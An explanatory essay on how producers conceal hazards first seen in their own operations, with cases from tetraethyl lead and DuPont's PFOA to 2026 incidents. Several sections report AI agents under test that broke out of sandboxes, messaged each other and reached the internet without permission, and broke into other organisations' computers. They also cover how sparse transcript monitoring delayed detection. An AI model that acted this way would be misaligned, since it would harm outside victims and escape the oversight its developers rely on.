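# How producers conceal hazards first seen inside their own operations, from tetraethyl lead to AI agents

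## What a producer learns first, and what counts as concealment

The people who make a new technology are often the first to see it do harm. Chemical workers handle a compound before any customer buys it, and an AI company's researchers run a model before the public can. Some of the companies and state bodies in charge have reported what they saw, while others have hidden it, in some cases for decades.

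A producer is the company or state body that makes or develops a technology and controls the site where people first use it. In-house harm is injury, damage or dangerous behaviour that first appears among the producer's staff or inside its operations. Concealment means withholding information about a hazard from people who could be hurt by it or could act on it, and doing so knowingly, which is the hardest part to establish.

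Five older cases show how differently producers have behaved. Tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that went on sale in the United States in 1923, poisoned workers in the plants that made it. Asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fibre, gave miners and factory workers lung disease and cancer, often decades after they inhaled it. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed people downwind. B.F. Goodrich, an American manufacturer, reported in 1974 that a rare liver cancer had killed workers who handled vinyl chloride, the gas it used to make PVC plastic. DuPont withheld findings about PFOA, a chemical it used to make non-stick coatings. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the law required DuPont to report them. In the newest cases, from 2026, AI models under test at the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

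### Why the producer sees it first

In the eighteenth century a physician noticed cancer of the scrotum in young chimney sweeps and blamed their work. *Identifying occupational carcinogens* (Loomis, Guha and colleagues, 2018) describes many similar discoveries and gives a practical reason for them: a workforce is a well-defined group of people, often with high exposure to something researchers can measure. Its list of 47 known occupational carcinogens includes asbestos and vinyl chloride. *Occupational cancer in developed countries* (Blair, Marrett and Beane Freeman, 2011) estimates that about a third of the definite or probable human carcinogens were first investigated in the workplace.

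These figures cover workplaces in general, not just producers. Chimney sweeps were exposed to soot that no one manufactured, and many people who fell ill from asbestos worked in shipyards that used it but didn't make it. A high dose explains why workers get sick early, but not why the producer should know before anyone else.

A producer can learn of a hazard first because it holds the health and employment records. A family doctor who sees one patient with a strange cough has little to go on. The company doctor may see six, and the company also knows which of them worked at the same machine, for how long, and who left ten years ago. This matters most for diseases with a long latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm, because by the time the illness appears, old personnel files may be the only link to the job. Outsiders often lack the data to find the connection. According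 to Loomis and colleagues, scientists have never evaluated most workplace exposures for cancer, because they lack adequate studies and exposure measurements.

### AI agents and internal use

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by running code, browsing the web or using other tools. Software passes the result of each action back to the model, which then produces the next one, until the task ends. Developers use agents in their own operations. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes agents doing significant engineering work at AI companies. Developers also test agents, usually in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to limit what an agent can affect outside it. In one common security test, "capture the flag", the agent has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of information.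 To measure what the underlying model can do, developers often run such tests with the usual safeguards against misuse reduced or switched off, which leaves them relying heavily on the sandbox to contain the agent.

Internal use means a developer running its own model for research, testing or company work, whether or not the public can also use that model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, counting only systems available exclusively to the organisation that develops them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside a company and are also sold outside it. The broader definition suits the 2026 incidents better because they involved both research prototypes and models that people outside the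 companies could use.

For AI companies, the counterpart of the high dose is the strong model, which they can use before the public does. Stix and colleagues point out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. They expected developers to discover many faults only after something had gone wrong in use. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* and reported that both companies still hold models far more powerful than their public ones.

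Outsiders have few ways of finding out what AI models do when companies use them internally. A product on the market generates user reports, press coverage and independent research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that internal use generates none of these, so regulators depend on what companies choose to tell them. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

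That argument is weaker when the effects reach beyond the company, as they did in 2026. Unlike in most of the chemical cases, most of the harm from the AI agents fell on outsiders, whose systems the agents entered, although staff were usually the first people in a position to see what the agents were doing. The nearest older parallel is Sverdlovsk, where the spores drifted beyond the facility. Outside victims may notice the harm without the producer's help. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside testers sometimes see the behaviour first. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers cases that two independent testers found, one of them the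 UK AI Security Institute.

But outsiders do not reliably detect these incidents. Anthropic tried to tell three organisations that its models had broken into their systems, and the two it reached had noticed nothing. A break-in also has no equivalent of the sick worker, who can see another doctor, talk to a reporter or sue. If the victim misses it, nearly all the evidence is in logs that the developer or its testing partner holds.

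### Detection lag and notification lag

Detection lag is the time between an event and the producer noticing it. Notification lag is the time between the producer noticing the event and telling those affected, a regulator or the public. Notification lag can differ for each of these groups.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives enough dates to measure both the detection lag and the notification lag. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The longest detection lag was therefore around three months. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations it could reach on 27 July and published on 30 July, so the notification lag was three days for those organisations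 and six for the public. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the first search missed. It came to light only in August, a detection lag of about seven months.

Anthropic's staff could have searched the transcripts sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that, for evaluations, the company generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact. A developer can hold a record that no one has read, partly because there are so many records. The wider search after the January discovery covered roughly 481 million transcripts. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) suggests how much there may be to sort through.

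A short notification lag can make a producer look better than it is. The lag starts when the producer notices a hazard, so a producer that rarely looks, or deliberately avoids looking, may report every discovery within days and still leave people exposed for months.

### Six steps from ignorance to destruction

A producer's silence about a hazard looks much the same to outsiders whatever the reason for it. The scale below separates six situations by what the producer's people knew and intended.

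| Step | What is going on | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Undetected harm | Nobody at the producer has noticed the harm | Records of when someone first noticed, and no sign of earlier suspicion |
| 2. Detected but not understood | Someone has seen a sign but missed its cause or importance | The original note or alert, who read it, and what they concluded then |
| 3. Strategic ignorance | Someone suspects a hazard and chooses not to investigate, so as not to hold knowledge that would create a duty or a liability | Proof of the suspicion, and of a deliberate act to avoid confirming it |
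| 4. Delay in telling | The producer understands the hazard but has not told people who need to know | The date it understood, the date it told each audience, and its reason for the gap |
| 5. Narrowed or misleading version | The producer gives an account that omits or distorts facts that matter | The account, set beside what its authors knew on the day they issued it |
| 6. Denial or destruction of evidence | The producer denies what it knows, or removes the records | Proof that the speaker knew the denial was false, or that the person removing the records knew what they showed |

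The steps are ordered by intent, not by damage, and undetected harm can kill more people than a lie does. Producers can also skip steps.

Suppose a company makes a new solvent for cleaning printing presses. Three workers in the mixing room have numb fingers, and none of them mentions it (undetected harm). Two later visit the plant doctor, who writes down "strain" (detected but not understood). When a fourth worker reports numbness, the doctor suspects the solvent and asks to test everyone in the room. The manager also suspects the solvent but refuses, telling a colleague he wants no results on file (strategic ignorance). A new doctor runs the tests anyway and finds nerve damage in nine of twelve workers, and the manager withholds the results for four months while a large customer signs a contract (delay). He then tells the workers that "a few sensitive individuals" should wear gloves (a misleading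 version). When an inspector calls, he says the plant has had no cases, and that evening he shreds the clinic's file.

In a large organisation, different people know different things, and Alvesson (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, does not treat organisations as having a single strategic intent. At OpenAI, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about eight weeks before the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says that the leaders handling a related incident in early July did not understand the significance of the messages. If that is right, some employees knew in May, but it is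 misleading to say that OpenAI did, and the case belongs on the second step. Placing it higher would require evidence that somebody understood the danger and withheld the information, or arranged for it not to reach others.

Strategic ignorance is the hardest step to prove because its purpose is to avoid having the knowledge. In an interview with New Humanist, the sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term broadly, for the ability to exploit what is unknown to gain or keep power. She says psychologists tend to mean a person's avoidance of uncomfortable facts. *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* quotes an earlier definition of hers that includes using unknowns to "deny liability in the aftermath of disaster", which is the sense closest to the one in the scale.

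American courts have a test for something similar, wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court set out in a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, text at FindLaw). A defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. One company in the case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court said that a wilfully blind defendant "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts" (reproduced in Vermont Legislature, 2024), and that the test demands more than recklessness or negligence. By that standard, a developer that reads only a sample of its transcripts because it has too many is not wilfully blind, but one that stopped sampling after a warning, so as to find nothing further, might be. Where the evidence meets the test, it is reasonable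 to treat strategic ignorance as concealment, even though the producer never quite knew what it kept from others.

Whether a delay counts as concealment depends on the reason for it. A producer may need a few days to check a finding, close a security hole or reach the victims before their attackers read about it in the news. Waiting for a contract or a share sale has no such justification. Accounts that grow over time need to be judged with the same care. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes fuller reports that followed the companies' initial disclosures in July. One would expect an honest investigation in progress to produce incomplete early accounts, and Anthropic described its first post as reflecting its current understanding. An early account counts as a narrowed version only if the company already knew the rest and the omission mattered.

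### Who is kept in the dark

A producer can be open with one group and silent towards another. In the solvent example the workers eventually heard something, although it was misleading, while the printers who used the product heard nothing. At least five audiences need separate treatment:

- exposed workers, who can protect themselves, see a doctor or leave;
- other producers, who may be running the same process with the same fault;
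- regulators, who can order changes or stop the work;
- outsiders at risk, such as neighbours, customers or the owners of computers that an agent might reach;
- the public, including researchers and journalists who can check a producer's account.

Disclosure also alerts other producers, an audience that is easy to overlook. Anthropic began its July review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and it found break-ins that neither it nor the victims it contacted had known about. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face and a regulator, those break-ins might have gone undetected for longer.

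A producer that tells some people more than others is not necessarily concealing a hazard. In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the company notified each agency involved and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The agencies could therefore act on the information, although the public could not check the company's judgement that the real-world impact was minimal. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar approach to internal use in general, in which the public receives summaries while regulators and trusted third parties receive sensitive details.

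The value of such an arrangement depends on what the third party can then say. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR non-public information about the agents they used internally. The developers decided which of this information METR could publish, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public learning of it. METR kept control of its conclusions and said when it considered a redaction highly relevant to them. Even so, an outside evaluator may know about a hazard while the people exposed to it do not.

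## When silence pays the producer

A producer that understands a hazard can warn the people at risk and bear the cost now, or keep quiet and perhaps pay more later. A short formula gives a rough idea of which is cheaper.

Let D be the cost of disclosing now, which covers repairs, compensation, lost sales and any fine for the hazard itself. If the secret comes out later, the producer pays D anyway, plus an extra penalty X for having hidden it. The chance of exposure, meaning that the secret comes out, is p, and T is the number of years until it does. The last term, δ (delta), is the yearly discount factor, which expresses how much less a cost weighs if it falls a year later. Companies discount in this way because money they don't have to spend yet can earn a return in the meantime. At δ = 0.95, a bill of 100 due next year weighs 95 today, and the same bill due in ten years weighs about 60.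 Silence pays when

D > p × δ^T × (D + X)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that D is 100, X is 200 and δ is 0.95. A producer whose secret comes out pays 300. If that happens after one year, the 300 has a present value of 285, so silence pays only if the chance of exposure is below about 0.35. If it happens after 25 years, the present value is only about 83, less than the 100 that disclosure would cost, so silence pays even if exposure is certain.

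| Years until exposure (T) | What the later bill of 300 weighs today | Silence pays if the chance of exposure is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | below 0.35 |
| 5 | 232 | below 0.43 |
| 10 | 180 | below 0.56 |
| 20 | 108 | below 0.93 |
| 25 | 83 | anything up to certainty |

With these numbers the turning point comes at between 21 and 22 years, and many asbestos cancers take longer than that to appear.

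A penalty must be very large to deter silence when exposure is decades away. If exposure is 25 years away and has a one in five chance of happening, the penalty, X, must be about 1,700, or 17 times the cost of disclosing, to make silence unprofitable. Many producers could not pay that much, and a penalty larger than a company's total wealth deters it no more than one that bankrupts it.

### Owning up after hiding something

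Once a producer has hidden a hazard, admitting it means paying D + X immediately and for certain. Staying quiet means paying the same amount later, and only if the concealment is discovered. Silence is therefore always cheaper in this simple model, however large the penalty.

Suppose exposure is a year away and 90 per cent likely. A producer that has only just found the hazard would lose 100 by disclosing it and can expect to lose about 257 by staying silent, so it discloses. One that has been hiding the hazard would lose 300 by disclosing it, more than the expected loss from silence, so it keeps quiet. The penalty meant to deter concealment therefore discourages this producer from confessing. A new manager who had no part in the original decision faces the same calculation.

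A discount for producers that report themselves changes this. If the regulator waives X, reporting costs 100 again and the second producer reports. Cutting X by a little under a quarter is also enough here, because it brings the cost of reporting below 257. But this leniency does not reduce D. A producer that expects exposure in 25 years would stay silent even with a full waiver, because the repairs alone cost more than 83, the value it places on the whole future bill.

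*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) makes the general case for such discounts. In its model, a regulator inspects some people at random and fines those who have caused harm. Suppose it inspects one person in ten and the fine is 1,000, so anyone who has caused harm can expect to pay 100 on average. The regulator then offers a fine of 100, or slightly less, to anyone who reports the harm before being inspected. People who have caused harm lose nothing by accepting, so they report. Causing harm still costs them about 100, so deterrence holds, and the regulator saves the cost of inspecting everyone who reported. Kaplow and Shavell prove that the best scheme with self-reporting is always better than the best scheme without it.

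The discount works only if the regulator keeps inspecting people who stay silent, because otherwise they expect no fine and have no reason to report. In the model, people report before they know whether an inspector is coming. If a producer could wait until a journalist called and still get the full discount, it would lose nothing by hiding the hazard until then. The discount should therefore shrink with delay or end once an investigation begins. Some proposals for AI developers include a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who report a problem themselves.

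In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency let chemical companies report risks they should have reported earlier without facing the full penalties. Companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined (Shapira and Zingales, 2026, *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*). Some may have concerned trivial risks that cautious lawyers wanted on file, but so many reports are hard to explain unless many companies had been withholding information and thought the agency was unlikely to find out.

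### DuPont's sums in 1984

Shapira and Zingales also did a version of the payoff calculation for a real company. In May 1984, DuPont's executives met to discuss PFOA, which the company had just found in the drinking water around its plant in West Virginia. They could stop using the chemical, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They chose the third option and more than doubled production. The decision was about cutting emissions, not disclosing them, but the calculation also compares a certain cost now with a larger, uncertain one later.

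The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in 1984 money. DuPont's known penalties and settlements later totalled a little over $1.1 billion, more than half of it paid in 2017. These payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the meeting, when discounted at 9.8 per cent a year, the 1984 interest rate on short-term US government debt. Shapira and Zingales point out that executives who cared only about shareholders would have built the incinerator only if they thought the chance of having to pay was above 19 per cent. By a deliberately low estimate, the emissions did $369 million of harm to nearby residents' health.

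No one knows how likely DuPont's executives thought it was that the company would have to pay. Shapira and Zingales argue that they must have put the chance below 19 per cent, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events. The victims found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's lawyers had written candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people. If these events were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four was about 6 per cent.

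That part of the argument is weaker than the arithmetic. Almost any outcome looks improbable if one multiplies the probabilities of the steps that led to it, and the secret might have come out in some other way. The response to the 1991 amnesty is better evidence that a chemical company in the 1980s could expect to escape notice.

### Why silence does not give the secret away

So far the formula has rested on the strong assumption that people infer nothing from a company's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument that silence should reveal bad news, a result known as unravelling.

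Suppose five companies sell products with expected harm of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per unit. Everyone knows that each company knows its own figure and could prove it. If all five keep quiet, customers assume each product does the average harm, 50. The companies at 0 and 25 gain by publishing their figures, so they do. The average among the three silent companies is now 75, so the company at 50 publishes too. The average of the remaining two is 87.5, so the company at 75 also publishes. Only the company at 100 is still silent, and anyone can work out its figure.

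If markets worked like this, a producer could not hide a hazard by saying nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers nonetheless withhold information whose release would not damage their business, such as earnings forecasts, because outsiders often cannot tell whether they have any to withhold.

The outcome changes if the market also includes five companies that have never tested their products, whose harm is 50 on average. Customers can't distinguish them from companies that tested and kept the result to themselves. The tested companies at 0, 25 and 50 still publish, but those at 75 and 100 now stay silent, because the average harm across the seven silent companies is about 61, which is lower than their own. Customers therefore assume the most dangerous product is only slightly worse than average, and they judge the untested companies a little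 too harshly. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached the same conclusion in a model of companies that must pay to learn how harmful their products are.

Outsiders are in a much stronger position when they can find out whether a producer has looked for a hazard, even if they can't see what it found. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that a company can withhold less bad news when investors are more likely to know it has received information. The same uncertainty arises with AI agents, since people outside a company can't tell whether anyone has read its transcripts.

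Unravelling also fails for simpler reasons. A producer usually loses something by publishing a hazard, which is why the formula contains D. Some customers always assume a product is safe, and according to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small number of them reduces the incentive to disclose. Most importantly, people can infer something from silence only if they know there is a question to ask. As Shapira and Zingales note, someone who drinks contaminated water has usually never heard of the chemical in it.

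When buyers cannot tell a company that is withholding bad news from one that has no news, heavier penalties can make disclosure less likely. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must pay damages to buyers if he is found to have withheld bad news. The seller discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of detection rises. According to Dye's 2015 draft, buyers pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing because they know they may be compensated later, and the higher price gives more sellers a reason to stay silent. This holds as long as the damages a seller can expect to pay are smaller than the amount by which buyers overpaid.

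This result probably doesn't carry over to most in-house harm. It depends on victims who buy something and adjust the price they will pay because they expect compensation. A factory's neighbours buy nothing from it, and workers who don't know about a hazard cannot ask for higher wages to cover it. In the formula, which has no such market, a larger X always makes hiding less attractive to a producer that has not yet hidden anything.

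### When it is cheaper not to know

The same calculation can favor strategic ignorance. A producer that never investigates has no findings to hide, so if the hazard comes to light it pays D but not X. Suppose there is an even chance that the hazard will be exposed in a year. Disclosure costs 100 and hiding has an expected cost of about 143, so a producer that knew of the hazard would disclose it. If it had never found out, its expected cost would be only about 48. A producer that would disclose a bad test result therefore has a good financial reason not to order the test.

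Polinsky and Shavell trace the problem to the duty to disclose itself. In the example of the ten companies, suppose each earns 100 minus the harm that customers expect from its product. Customers expect harm of about 61 from a silent company, so an untested company earns just over 39. A company that tests, and may keep quiet about a bad result, earns 100, 75 or 50 if the result is good and just over 39 if it is bad, for an average of just under 61. The test is therefore worth about 21 to the company. If the law makes every company publish what it knows, customers can trust that a silent company is untested, so they expect harm of 50 and the company earns 50. A company that tests also earns 50 on average, because it must publish bad results as well as good ones. Since testing no longer raises its average earnings, the company won't pay for a test.

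In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing still has some value to a company that must disclose the results, because the company can set its price to suit them. But testing is always worth less than it would be if the company could keep quiet, so companies learn less, although the public learns everything they know. Whether society gains or loses from the duty to disclose depends on the numbers used in the model.

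Economists disagree about how much the missing tests matter. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that sellers who are allowed to keep quiet spend too much on investigation, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that this requirement no longer gives the best possible result if the owner already knows more than the buyer before investigating. A producer with its own clinic and personnel records is usually in that position. A missing test is also worse when the result would have prompted workers to leave a room than when it would only have changed the price of a house.

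A government could avoid the problem by requiring tests as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would be better if regulators knew which tests to require, but regulators often don't. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, American rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test mattresses for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke.

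Another solution is to make penalties independent of what the producer knew. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful or ignorant it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that it then has a reason to test, if only to set the right price. In practice, this works only if victims can identify the cause of their illness and the company still exists to be sued. For diseases with a long latency, p is again low and T is again distant.

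The American test for wilful blindness deals with part of the problem, but only where a court has evidence that a producer deliberately avoided learning the facts. DuPont left such evidence in 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study PFOA further and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued", as Shapira and Zingales report.

### Managers, workers, rivals and states

The formula treats the producer as a single decision-maker who will still be there when the liabilities come due, but individual managers don't stay that long. Someone who expects to leave in five years takes all the blame for a costly disclosure today and has little to fear from a scandal in year 25. Shapira and Zingales traced the 29 people who sat on DuPont's board in 1984. By the time the press began to cover PFOA seriously in 2003, 19 of them had died or retired. A search of news archives found no damage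 to the reputations of the executives who had sent or received the key documents. The only one the press mentioned was the chief medical officer, whose memos had warned the others. Most of the board belonged to a bonus scheme whose total payout depended on the company's earnings.

The law can also reduce what a producer owes its own staff. Under workers' compensation, an employer pays fixed benefits for injuries at work regardless of fault, and in return workers usually give up the right to sue. If such a scheme cut the later bill from 300 to 120, silence would pay in the one-year example unless exposure was at least 88 per cent likely. Some jurisdictions let workers sue an employer that deliberately hid their illness. This restores part of the penalty, but only if the workers find out.

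If several producers share a hazard and one discloses it, its customers may switch to the others, so D is higher for the first to disclose than it would be if all disclosed together. Polinsky and Shavell leave this out by assuming that every company makes a different product. A disclosure also makes exposure more likely for the other producers, because journalists, regulators and customers now know what to look for. Rivals therefore have a reason to discourage one another from disclosing, and an industry that agrees to keep quiet removes one of the most likely sources of exposure.

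State bodies fit the formula least well. The Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk had no customers or shareholders to lose. Disclosure may mean revealing a secret weapons programme or admitting that the state has broken a treaty, and no one can sensibly put a price on either. A state may also control the hospitals, newspapers and courts that would normally bring the secret out.

Companies have less power than that, but they too can lower p and lengthen T. Shapira and Zingales describe how chemical companies offer victims larger settlements in return for strict confidentiality. Most victims accept because the benefit of a public warning goes to strangers.

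### Forces in favour of disclosure

Delay can increase the cost of the hazard itself. The worked example kept D at 100 for 25 years, which assumes that no one else comes into contact with the hazard in the meantime. If D instead grows by 5 per cent a year as more people do, it reaches about 339 by year 25. With X added, the later bill is worth about 149 today, and silence pays only if the chance of being found out is below 0.67. Faster growth would favour disclosure even more. Early warning also lets people protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell note that a company liable for all the harm its product does has a reason to publish even bad news, so that customers will use the product more carefully.

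The expected cost of hiding a hazard also depends on how many people know about it. Suppose that, instead of exposure coming on a single date, each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance every year of revealing the secret. If two people know, the expected cost of hiding is about 82, still less than the 100 that disclosure would cost. If three know, it is about 108, and if twenty know, it is about 233, so on these assumptions it makes no financial sense to keep a secret that a whole department shares. The cost rises quickly because exposure could now come in the early years, when discounting does little to reduce it.

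Real secrets last longer than this because a leak exposes a hazard only if someone believes it and acts on it. Residents near DuPont's plant said no local journalist would cover their story, and the company was one of the area's biggest employers and advertisers. Employees may also know only part of the story, or stay quiet out of loyalty to colleagues. Still, former employees no longer depend on the company for a salary, and a producer can't easily predict which of them will talk.

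Insurers and customers can increase what a producer loses if its concealment is discovered. An insurer may refuse a claim if it learns that the company hid a known hazard when it bought the policy, which leaves the company to pay the victims itself. The evidence on reputation is less encouraging. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties. Investors apparently did not expect customers to punish them much further. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019), using newer data, also found no significant reputational penalty on average.

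Those two studies cover environmental violations in general, not concealment, and most of the victims were presumably outsiders. Research that Shapira and Zingales summarise suggests that companies suffer more when they mistreat people they have contracts with, such as customers and investors, than when they harm third parties. A producer therefore risks losing business if it hides a hazard from its customers, but has to worry mainly about the courts if it hides one from its neighbours.

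## Tetraethyl lead: calling the deaths a factory problem

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid compound of lead that stops petrol engines from "knocking". An engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston squeezes the mixture of petrol and air harder before the spark lights it. But a tightly squeezed mixture made with 1920s petrol burned 60 or 70 times too fast. The driver heard a knock, and much of the energy heated the cylinder walls.

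Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, described the search for a cure for engine knock at a government conference in May 1925 (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). Iodine stopped the knock at about 3 per cent of the fuel, and aniline, a chemical used to make dyes, did so at 2 per cent, but neither was available in large enough quantities. Tetraethyl lead needed only about one part in 1,300. It left lead oxide on the spark plugs, so the researchers added a bromine compound that combined with the lead and carried it out of the engine. Cars that used the fuel would therefore put lead into the air.

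Tetraethyl lead dissolves in fat, so it enters the body through the skin as well as the lungs, and it attacks the brain. Workers first had nightmares, then could not sleep or eat, and their blood pressure and temperature fell. In severe cases they became violent and hallucinated, often seeing winged insects. Small doses add up, and a man could feel well until he had absorbed a dangerous amount. Thomas Midgley, who led the General Motors work on the additive, told the conference that his staff had watched for the familiar signs of lead poisoning, which appeared only after a man was seriously ill.

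Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, on 1 February 1923. DuPont, which owned about a third of General Motors, made the additive, tetraethyl lead, at Deepwater, New Jersey, and General Motors prepared it for sale at Dayton. Standard Oil of New Jersey built its own plant at Bayway, across the harbour from New York. In August 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive as "Ethyl".

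In 1923 Midgley estimated that the partners could capture a fifth of the American petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005). Those figures imply a market of 6 billion gallons a year. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion in 1925, which would have doubled the value of the same share. Irénée du Pont, DuPont's president, told a senior manager to treat the work like a "war order", because every day saved was a day's lead over possible competitors.

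The companies had warnings before the first sale. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on the compound for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". In October 1922 another chemist, William Mansfield Clark, wrote to the Public Health Service that early production had already caused several very serious cases of lead poisoning, and that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger that December. Midgley replied that the question had received serious consideration, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales to the public began about a month later.

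### Fifteen deaths at three plants

Published totals for the workers killed run from 11 to 19. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour research group, told the 1925 conference that 11 had died. Kovarik's 2005 article gives 19, and *A century of tragedy* (Kovarik, 2021) gives 17.

Two documents from 1925 resolve most of the difference and together support a total of 15 deaths. One, a 22 June article that names the Deepwater dead, survives in a reprint alongside the New York Times' *Production Hazard in Tetraethyl Lead* (1925). The other is *Progress Report No. VI* (1925), dated 1 April, from the Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning, which consisted of three doctors, one each from General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont.

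| Plant | Deaths | When | People poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayton (General Motors) | 2 | April 1924 | about 60 |
| Deepwater (DuPont) | 8 | September 1923 to March 1925 | about 300 |
| Bayway (Standard Oil) | 5 | October 1924 | 71 |

The committee listed only six deaths at Deepwater. It had received no data from DuPont since a visit on 16 February, and six appears to be the number who had died by then. A millwright and his helper died afterwards. The committee could only put a question mark for the number of poisonings at Deepwater, even though one of its members represented DuPont. Burnham's figure of 149 poisonings at all three plants was also far too low because her Deepwater data were incomplete, with records of just 28 cases, none later than May 1924.

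A man named Demesse, who fell ill after working at Deepwater, may have been a sixteenth death. His death certificate gave typhoid as the cause. His cousin told the Times that a doctor had found typhoid germs but said the lead poisoning "didn't help him any". Kovarik's higher totals also include one or two more deaths at Bayway than the committee recorded, perhaps because some men died later.

The committee wrote that by 20 March only one of the 66 Bayway survivors was still unwell, and that his symptoms had almost gone. But Kovarik describes a Bayway worker, Joseph Leslie, who spent 40 years in a psychiatric hospital while his relatives, except his wife and later his son, believed he had died. If Kovarik's account is right, the committee was badly wrong about at least one man.

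### Two days at Bayway, 21 months at Deepwater

The first Bayway worker died on Saturday 25 October 1924, and a horrified county official called the district attorney. The plant was close to the most competitive newspaper market in the world, and by Monday the story was on the front pages. Four more men died within days of the first.

Frank Durr, who had worked for DuPont since he was 12, was the first to die at Deepwater, on 21 September 1923. No newspaper printed the plant's full toll until 21 months later. The deaths came one or two at a time over a year and a half. DuPont owned the town next to the plant, and according to the Times the du Ponts also owned the daily papers in Wilmington, across the river. A local editor said his paper had printed nothing about Durr because it "couldn't get" the story.

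DuPont was not responsible for all of this silence. When Robert Huntsinger died in February 1925, the county physician saw no reason to call the coroner because the cause was an occupational disease, not an accident. DuPont had also publicly admitted that the work had killed people. On 30 October 1924, with Bayway in the headlines, Irénée du Pont said that men had been poisoned during the experimental period, "even to the extent of fatalities", but he gave no number. Rumour then exaggerated the toll, and in November newspapers reported nine deaths at Deepwater when there had been four.

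His statement that the plant had met "only slight difficulties" in the past several months was misleading. Three men had died there since July, one of them ten days before the statement. DuPont's publicity department used nearly the same words in February 1925, after two more deaths. It also said that the company had closed the plant to make it safer, but New Jersey's chief labour official, Andrew McBride, had ordered the closure.

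In May, W. F. Harrington, a DuPont general manager, went further, saying in front of the Surgeon General that the last death in the company's original process had been in July 1924 and that nobody in that plant had been very seriously sick since. But Frank Hanley had died in August and Sim Jones in October, months before the new process began. Harrington may not have counted Jones, a janitor, as part of manufacturing. His failure to mention Hanley is harder to explain, because Hanley was a plant worker whose death certificate listed tetraethyl lead as the cause.

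C. K. Weston, who ran DuPont's publicity bureau, denied that the company had suppressed anything. He said it had not treated the early deaths as news because the public took no interest in such things before Bayway. He also pointed out that McBride, the regulator, had the complete list by June 1925. But the men hired at Deepwater in 1923 and 1924 had gone to work without that information.

### Doctors who would not speak

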